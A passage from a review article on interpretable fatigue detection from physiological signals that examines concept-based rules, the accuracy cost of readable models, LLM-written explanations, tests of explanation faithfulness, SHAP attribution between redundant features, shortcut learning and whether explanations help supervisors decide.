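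Readable rules make one flaw easy to see. The first region had no lower limit on movement, so it would have classified a person standing still as not fatigued. The researchers noticed this and restricted the region to the range of movement they had observed, with separate limits for people aged up to 40 and over 40.

### Rules built on concepts

A concept-based model first converts its inputs into a few quantities that people can understand, then uses only those to reach its output. Jamalifard, Lei and colleagues (2026) combined this idea with logical rules in *A Neuro-Symbolic System for Interpretable Multimodal Physiological Signals Integration*. They took measurements from 18 adults before and after about 30 minutes of visual search and mental arithmetic. An eye tracker recorded gaze, and light sensors on the forehead measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Participants rested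 their chins on a support, so the set-up was very different from an ordinary wearable.

The system turns 90 features into four concepts, each scored from 0 to 1: eye-movement dynamics, gaze stability, activity in the front of the brain, and a combination of eye and brain signals. Three rules use these scores. The second rule is "if gaze stability is high or frontal brain activity is high, fatigue is likely". For a concept score C with threshold τ, the system first calculates:

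C̃ = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(C − τ)))

It then combines the two converted scores, a and b, as a + b − ab and multiplies the result by a learned weight. Suppose both thresholds are 0.5, gaze stability is 0.9 and frontal activity is 0.2. The converted scores are 0.69 and 0.35, which combine to 0.80 before weighting. If both concepts were absent, the combined score would still be 0.47. "High" in the rule is therefore a matter of degree, and the combined score never reaches zero.

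The wording of the rules is also misleading. Both concepts in the second rule fell with fatigue (correlations of −0.65 and −0.68), although the rule treats high values as signs of fatigue. Eye-movement dynamics rose strongly with fatigue (0.86), but the rule based on them was slightly less active in fatigued windows. According to the paper, learned weights adjust for such reversals. That may preserve accuracy, but a user who reads the rules literally would misunderstand how the system works.

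The concept names also call for caution, because the researchers chose them by checking which features each concept correlated with. The training data had no labels for "gaze stability", for example. For eye-movement dynamics, the strongest reported correlation was only 0.43, with gaze acceleration.

The system is more useful for finding people it doesn't suit. Accuracy on people left out of training ranged from 54% to 97%. The researchers calculated how strongly the concepts correlated with each person's fatigue labels, and this "concept fidelity" correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.84). Some correlation is expected because both measures use the same labels. The rules add more specific information, since for a few participants they changed in the opposite direction from most of the group. A developer could use these reversals to find people like Carla, the invented driver whose heart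 rate rises when she is sleepy, but only after collecting labelled data from them.

### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Readable models are often less accurate than opaque ones, but the gap varies widely. *Real-time detection of rider fatigue* (Hayat, Soenandi and Harsono, 2026) compared both types using heartbeat and skin conductance data from 30 male motorcyclists on real roads. The table shows its test results alongside those of the other studies. In Puspasari's study, the readable model is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results.

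| Study | Readable models | Black-box models | Tested on new people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narteni and colleagues | 77–82% | 79–90% | Not stated |
| Hayat and colleagues | 84–85% | 88–94% | Not stated |
| Jamalifard and colleagues | 72.1% | 67–69%, or 72.0% for the same network without rules | Yes |
| Puspasari and colleagues, long driving | 75.1% | 76–77% | Yes |
| Puspasari and colleagues, lack of sleep | 56.7% | 70–71% | Yes |

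In the motorcycle study, the best black-box model made about 6 errors per 100 cases and the best readable model about 15. This gap is not clear evidence for black boxes, because a random split would favour flexible models, which are better at memorising individuals, as the random forest's results in Song's controller study suggest. Some of the motorcycle figures are also inconsistent. For example, the rule-based model's F1 score is higher than both its precision and its recall, which is impossible because F1 is an average of the two.

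The motorcycle study's explanations conflict with its sample data. According to LIME, a lower heart rate and longer beat intervals made fatigue less likely. But in the published examples, the fatigued rider had a lower heart rate than the fit rider (about 98 beats per minute versus about 109), and the fatigued examples had longer beat intervals. A few rows may not represent the whole dataset, but a developer should resolve such a conflict before showing the explanation to riders.

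In tests on new people, the loss from using a readable model ranged from nothing to 14 percentage points. Among the emergency responders, logistic regression did better than both more complex models, so it makes sense to try a readable model first. If a black box is much more accurate on new people, as it was for lack of sleep in Puspasari's study, the gain may justify giving up some readability. The gain in that study came from fewer false alarms, because all three models detected only 62–64% of the sleep-deprived cases. If the difference is a point or two, the readable model makes more sense because it is easier to check and correct. For instance, Wang and colleagues could see the conflicting effects of breathing rate directly in the signs of their regression weights.

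### Putting explanations into words

A list of SHAP values means little to most wearers, so some researchers use language models to write explanations. The emergency responder project gave Llama 3.3 only the borderline cases, where logistic regression put the chance of high fatigue between 45% and 55%. The model has 70 billion parameters and ran on the researchers' own computers.

For each case, Llama received the wristband data, the probability from logistic regression and the five most similar examples from the training data. It also received rules that the researchers had produced by giving another language model, GPT-5, data from one person at each of ten levels of fatigue. Llama returned a classification, a confidence score and a written reason that referred to the rules or examples. The system then combined Llama's answer with the probability from logistic regression.

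Adding Llama changed the classification of 96 of the 329 borderline cases, correcting 58 errors and introducing 38 new ones. Accuracy on these cases rose from 55.6% to 61.7%, but 67.5% of them were high-fatigue, so always answering "high" would have been more accurate than the combined system. Over the whole test set, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.8%. The reported precision and recall imply that about 72% of all cases were high-fatigue, so the full system again did no better than always answering "high". Newer language models might use the information better, but they can't recover signs of fatigue that the wristband didn't record.

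Llama's written reasons support its own answer. They don't explain how logistic regression reached 48% or 53%, as a user might expect, because Llama was given the probability but not the weights behind it. The rules and SHAP sometimes gave opposite results. For example, the rules linked few steps to fatigue, while SHAP showed that many steps raised XGBoost's prediction.

One psychiatrist checked the explanations by reviewing the rules and examples used in a selection of borderline cases, and found them clinically meaningful and helpful. The researchers did not test whether firefighters or their supervisors understood the explanations, or whether a reader could tell the 58 corrections from the 38 new errors.

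## Can the explanations be trusted, and do they make use safer?

Some explanation methods describe a detector's calculations fairly accurately, but others produce convincing heat maps that would look much the same if the detector had learned nothing. Even an accurate explanation may only show that the detector uses the wrong signal, or may not help a driver or supervisor decide what to do. An explanation therefore needs separate checks of whether it matches what the model computes (faithfulness), whether the signals it highlights fit what is known about the body (plausibility), and whether it helps people make better decisions.

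### Does the explanation match the model?

Researchers test faithfulness in several ways. In a randomisation test, they replace the network's learned weights with random ones, or retrain it on shuffled labels, and produce the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend on what the network learned. In a deletion test, they remove the parts of the signal that the explanation rates most important and measure how far the network's output falls. They can also simulate EEG in which a single feature, such as a burst of waves at a certain moment, distinguishes the classes, and check whether the explanation highlights that feature.

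In *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested seven interpretation methods on the balanced lane-drift drowsiness recordings described earlier and on two other kinds of EEG. They trained two small convolutional networks and applied them to drivers left out of training. They then set short stretches of the signal to zero. If a heat map is faithful, deleting a stretch with more credit should change the output more.

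Integrated gradients, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did well. DeepLIFT and LRP work backwards through the network, dividing the output among the units that contributed to it. On the drowsiness data, the correlation between assigned credit and change in output was mostly between 0.8 and 1. Across all three datasets, deleting less than a tenth of the signal, starting with the highest-ranked points, brought the average probability of the network's chosen class below 20%.

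Plain gradients (also called saliency maps), deconvolution and guided backpropagation mostly did no better than random maps. A toy model that outputs 2*a* + *b* shows why. In a window where *a* = 0 and *b* = 3, the output is 3, all of it from *b*. Gradient × input correctly credits *a* with 0 and *b* with 3. A saliency map uses only the gradients, 2 and 1, so it ranks *a* first even though deleting *a* would not change the output.

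An explanation method that works well on average can still fail on a particular window. In one deletion test, removing the electrode that the map credited most raised the probability of the chosen class from 60% to 98% instead of lowering it. A similar-looking map from the other network passed the same kind of test, so nobody could have told by eye which map was good. Cui, Yuan and colleagues recommend running a deletion test on every explanation and showing the result beside it.

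Deletion tests also have a weakness. *Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures* warns that altering the data can create inputs unlike any the network was trained on. A real electrode rarely records a perfectly flat line, so the output may change because the input is unusual rather than because useful information is missing. For example, the pretrained model BrainOmni performed much better with missing electrodes than with electrodes set to zero.

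### Planted answers and pretrained models

Simulated EEG avoids some of this uncertainty because the researchers know what a correct explanation should show. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, trained convolutional networks on one-second simulated recordings that differed in the timing, frequency or location of a signal. They added noise with about 2 to 200 times the signal's power, then compared twelve explanation methods. DeepLIFT was the most consistent, closely followed by LRP and gradient × input.

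Saliency maps often highlighted the planted feature, but they changed little when the team randomised the weights or labels. A method that highlights whatever stands out most in a signal could produce this result, because the planted feature may be what stands out most in simulated data. A trustworthy explanation must therefore identify the right feature and also change when the network changes. Saliency was the most common method in the EEG papers the researchers surveyed in 2021, so older heat maps deserve some suspicion.

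Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests and located signals on the scalp well when noise was low, but it located them poorly in time, so it would be a bad choice for finding the two seconds of EEG that triggered an alarm.

Results for large pretrained models are more mixed. In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) tested six explanation methods on five such models that classified clinical EEG as normal or abnormal. They ranked the electrodes by how much credit each method gave them, then by how much the output fell when they masked each one. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a negative value means they tend to run in opposite directions. The table shows results for two of the methods. Occlusion assigns credit by masking parts of the signal and measuring the drop in output.

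| Model | Occlusion, normal EEG | Occlusion, abnormal EEG | Integrated gradients, normal EEG | Integrated gradients, abnormal EEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| EEGMamba | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| LaBraM | 0.72 | 0.63 | −0.15 | 0.55 |
| EEGPT | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| BIOT | −0.41 | 0.76 | −0.35 | 0.09 |

The negative score for occlusion is odd, because both occlusion and the test work by masking. Perhaps the two procedures filled the masked gaps differently, in which case the score depends partly on how researchers mask a signal. Ma and Wang suggest that some scores were low because the models had not learned the task well. They found no method that was best for every model, so a developer can't choose one from a published ranking and assume it will work.

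*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on real EEG using a task with a known answer. The heart's electrical field reaches the scalp, so the researchers trained LaBraM, a pretrained model, to detect heartbeats from EEG. An explanation should then highlight the electrode closest to the heart, and LRP did. However, repeated training runs sometimes produced the same map with its signs reversed. Such a map can show which electrode mattered, but it can't reliably show whether activity there made an output more or less likely, and a fatigue detector needs both kinds of information.

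How an explanation divides the signal also matters. *EEG-PRISM* (Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman, 2026) converts explanations that credit moments and electrodes into ones that credit frequencies and places in the brain. In simulated EEG, the method recovered the planted frequencies almost perfectly and the right location 69.2% of the time. In real recordings of seizures, it found the region where the seizure began in only 50% of cases. Location is harder because different patterns of brain activity can produce the same voltages on the scalp. A headband with a few electrodes would provide even less information about location.

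Apart from the driving data, these results come from simulated signals and other EEG tasks. Saliency maps are probably also weak for fatigue detectors, since the weakness follows from how the method works and also appeared in the drowsiness data. The scores can't be applied to other fatigue detectors because they changed with the model and the task. None of these comparisons tested models that use heartbeat features, such as random forests trained on HRV.

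### When two features carry the same information

Even a faithful method can divide credit arbitrarily between features that duplicate each other. Heart rate and average beat interval are an extreme case, since one is almost exactly the inverse of the other. Suppose a driver's heart rate falls from 75 to 60 beats per minute, so the interval rises from 800 to 1,000 milliseconds, and the predicted fatigue risk rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Three models could produce the same risk for every real recording and still get different SHAP credits:

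| Model | Credit for heart rate | Credit for beat interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only heart rate | 0.30 | 0 |
| Uses only the beat interval | 0 | 0.30 |
| Averages a risk from each | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Now suppose RMSSD has a credit of 0.20. It ranks second in the model where heart rate is the only measure of pulse speed, but first in the model that splits the credit. A paper on the second model might report that HRV matters more than heart rate, although the driver's slower pulse contributed 0.30 in total.

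The credit can also change even when the model stays the same, because SHAP software can fill in missing features in different ways. For the model that uses only heart rate, the software could draw a random heart rate from other recordings, and the beat interval would get no credit. It could instead choose a heart rate that fits the known interval. Each feature then gets 0.15, because the heart rate can be worked out from the interval. The first method shows which features the model uses in its calculation, while the second shows which features carry the information. Neither method is wrong, but papers are hard to compare when they don't state which one they used.

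Retraining without one feature can also mislead. If a developer removes heart rate and accuracy doesn't change, heart rate may look useless when the model is just using the beat interval instead. It is better to remove both together and report one combined credit for "how fast the heart beats". Neighbouring EEG electrodes also record much of the same activity, so Shama and colleagues warn that credit for individual electrodes can mislead.

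### Do the highlighted signals make sense?

Sleep research offers a rare chance to compare explanations with agreed physiology, because experts define each sleep stage partly by its brain rhythms. In *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram*, a network identified the sleep stages of healthy adults it had not been trained on with 86.8% accuracy. For each 30-second recording, the researchers compared how much each of 3,000 points contributed to the network's decision, according to the explanation, with the strength of the expected rhythm at that point, such as alpha waves when awake and delta waves in deep sleep.

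The match was weak even though the network was accurate. For integrated gradients, the best of the five methods, the average rank correlation ranged from 0.09 during wakefulness to 0.29 in deep sleep. Saliency scored 0.005 in deep sleep, and Grad-CAM did not exceed 0.025 in any stage. Grad-CAM was at a disadvantage because its map had only 718 points, which the software stretched to 3,000.

A low correlation could mean either that the heat map misrepresents the network or that the network uses something other than the expected rhythm, such as muscle activity that indicates wakefulness. A higher correlation is also ambiguous. Integrated gradients multiplies by the strength of the signal, so large waves tend to receive more credit whatever the network does. The researchers acknowledge that this may have raised the method's score, and they have not yet run randomisation tests.

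A physiologically plausible explanation is weaker evidence for a fatigue detector than for a sleep-stage classifier, because no brain rhythm or heart rate defines fatigue. Theta waves increase with hard thinking as well as drowsiness, and heart rate can rise or fall with fatigue. Researchers can therefore find a physiological reason for almost any ranking of features. In the driving study, they explained both a slower heart rate and shorter intervals between beats, even though a slower heart rate means longer intervals.

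A map can also combine the expected signal with an unwanted one. Širca and colleagues examined networks that detect imagined hand movements. The maps for three networks highlighted electrodes over the brain's movement areas, as expected, but also electrodes at the front of the head, probably because of eye movements. The researchers say a plausible map is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model is trustworthy. For fatigue, it may not even be necessary, because so little is settled about which signals are the right ones. An implausible map is therefore a good reason to investigate a detector, but it doesn't prove that the detector is wrong.

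### A plausible explanation of a useless detector

Data leakage can produce a detector that fails on new people but has a faithful and plausible explanation. Suppose the two people in the earlier leakage example are drivers with resting heart rates of 55 and 75. The first was fatigued in 80% of windows and the second in 20%, so a model tested on the same two drivers can reach 80% accuracy with the rule "below 65 means fatigued".

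The model has only learned to tell the two drivers apart, so it would classify a new driver with a resting heart rate of 60 as fatigued all day. SHAP would correctly attribute the model's predictions entirely to heart rate and show that lower values raise the predicted risk. A reader might take this as support for the model because it fits the finding that drowsiness generally lowers heart rate.

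Plotting the credit separately for each driver would reveal this, but a global ranking would not. Heart rate would push the output towards "fatigued" in every window from the first driver and towards "alert" in every window from the second, whatever their actual state. If a detector responds to fatigue, the credit should change as each person tires. A developer can check this without collecting new data.

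### Finding shortcuts and bad signals

The best case for explanations is that they help developers find mistakes. For example, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues trained LaBraM to tell whether people were moving, or imagining moving, their left or right fist. Most of the networks did little better than guessing on new people. LRP showed that these networks relied heavily on electrodes near the eyes. A target on the left or right of the screen indicated which fist to use, so the networks had probably learned from participants' eye movements towards it.

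Another study of recordings from the same collection supports this interpretation. Širca and colleagues found that most models lost more accuracy without the electrodes that should have been irrelevant than without those over the movement areas, and they also attribute this to eye movements. Their test does not depend on LRP being right because it measures a change in accuracy.

In the drowsiness data, Cui, Yuan and colleagues found a window in which the network had used noise from one electrode, probably a loose one, as evidence. Elsewhere it had treated muscle tension in the scalp as a sign of alertness. Using the noise was plainly an error, but relying on muscle tension is harder to judge. People do relax as they become drowsy, but a drowsy driver who chews gum might also produce that tension.

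Removing every signal that doesn't come from the brain can make a detector less accurate. Rapid blinks are a sign of alertness, but the usual cleaning removed them from the driving data, which lowered accuracy for one driver by about 30 percentage points. In another dataset, where people spelled words using brain signals, a network used blinks as a sign that the computer had chosen the right letter. The team considers this a shortcut, because the network was supposed to detect the brain's response to errors. Whether a detector should use blinks therefore depends on its purpose.

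Explanations could also show whether a detector tracks elapsed time instead of fatigue. Suppose skin temperature under a watch strap rises throughout a two-hour drive, and the explanation shows it adding more and more to the fatigue score. The developer could record the same people for two hours while they stay rested. If the amount added by temperature rises just as much, the detector is probably responding to how long they have worn the watch. Similarly, if a construction worker's fatigue score depends mainly on movement, the developer should check whether the score changes with the task when the worker is rested.

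An explanation could help a device reject bad readings. If it attributes an alarm mostly to a few seconds that the signal-quality check has marked as noisy, the device could withhold the alarm and display "no reading". Developers would have to check that this rule doesn't suppress correct alarms, since tired people may move and rub their eyes more, which can add noise to the signal.

Explanations can also help investigators after an incident. If a detector gave no alarm before a driver left the road, investigators could find the part of the signal that kept the fatigue score low, remove it and run the model again. This would show whether a loose sensor could have caused the miss. They could run this test only if the company had kept the raw signal, the exact version of the model and the alarm threshold. The result would explain the missing alarm but not prove that the driver was fatigued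 or that an alarm would have prevented the crash.

### Do explanations help people decide?

An explanation could help because the user often knows things that the detector doesn't. A crane operator who has just climbed the ladder to the cab may reasonably ignore an alarm after seeing that it depends on a high heart rate. But explanations also make it easier to dismiss a correct alarm. A sleepy driver who sees "low heart rate" may put it down to being fit.

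Research on clinicians gives some idea of the risks. *Clinicians’ Voice* (2024) notes that explanations are generally expected to improve performance and trust, but that some research complicates this expectation. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024) reviewed how explanations affect clinicians' trust in AI. They conclude that clinicians can become less accurate if they trust wrong advice too much or distrust correct advice. An explanation that increases trust therefore doesn't necessarily improve accuracy.

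DHInsights, a digital health publication, raises the related concern that the public may believe an answer is correct just because it comes with a plausible explanation. This would be especially dangerous with a fatigue detector that often gives false alarms or misses fatigue, since the explanations for its wrong outputs can be as fluent as those for its correct ones.

These findings probably apply better to a safety manager, who can check rosters and speak to the worker, than to a driver, who has to react within seconds while watching the road. A driver may need only a clear instruction and a notice when the signal is poor. The system could give the detailed explanation after the car has stopped.

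To make decisions better, an explanation has to help people tell correct alarms from false ones. Take the earlier example of a detector that gives 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, and suppose a supervisor acts on half of each:

| Information shown | Correct alarms acted on | False alarms acted on | Share of actions that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 8 of 16 (50%) | 49 of 98 (50%) | 14% |
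| Explanation that only raises trust | about 13 (80%) | about 78 (80%) | 14% |
| Explanation that helps the supervisor judge | about 13 (80%) | about 29 (30%) | 30% |

An explanation that only raises supervisors' trust in the detector would help them catch more fatigue, but telling them to act on more alarms would do the same. A survey asking whether supervisors found the explanations convincing could not distinguish this kind of explanation from one that helps them tell correct alarms from false ones.

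A trial could randomly assign managers to see the detector's output alone, with a real explanation, or with an explanation taken from another worker's recording. If the mismatched explanations increased trust as much as the real ones, managers would be responding to the presence of an explanation instead of its content. The trial should include many cases where the detector is wrong and compare managers' decisions with an independent measure of fatigue, such as reaction time. Drivers would need a separate simulator trial that also measured how long they looked away from the road.

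### Why an explanation can't replace a test on new people

An explanation of one person's recordings does not show how often the model will be right about someone else. Carla, the invented driver, has a heart rate that rises when she is sleepy. A detector trained on other people might classify her as alert when she is sleepy, and SHAP would attribute that output to her raised heart rate. The explanation would be faithful to the model and fit the usual physiology, but the classification would be wrong. Only a test that included people like her, with reliable labels, could show how often this happens.

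However, a test on new people can miss a shortcut that works for everyone in the experiment. Two of the LaBraM networks scored above 70% on new people in the fist task, where guessing would score 50%. Their heat maps highlighted electrodes at the sides of the head, close to areas that Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues associate more with eye movements than with the hands. If every participant looks towards the target, a network can use eye movements to classify new people's signals too. The shortcut would fail only when the screen no longer showed a target on one side.

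Drying electrode gel could have the same effect in a fatigue study that labels windows by elapsed time. It makes sense to test a detector on new people first, because a detector that is barely better than guessing is not ready for use, however good its explanations are. If it passes, explanations can suggest which shortcuts it might be using, and the developer can then test for them with rested control sessions, a different task or a new sensor.
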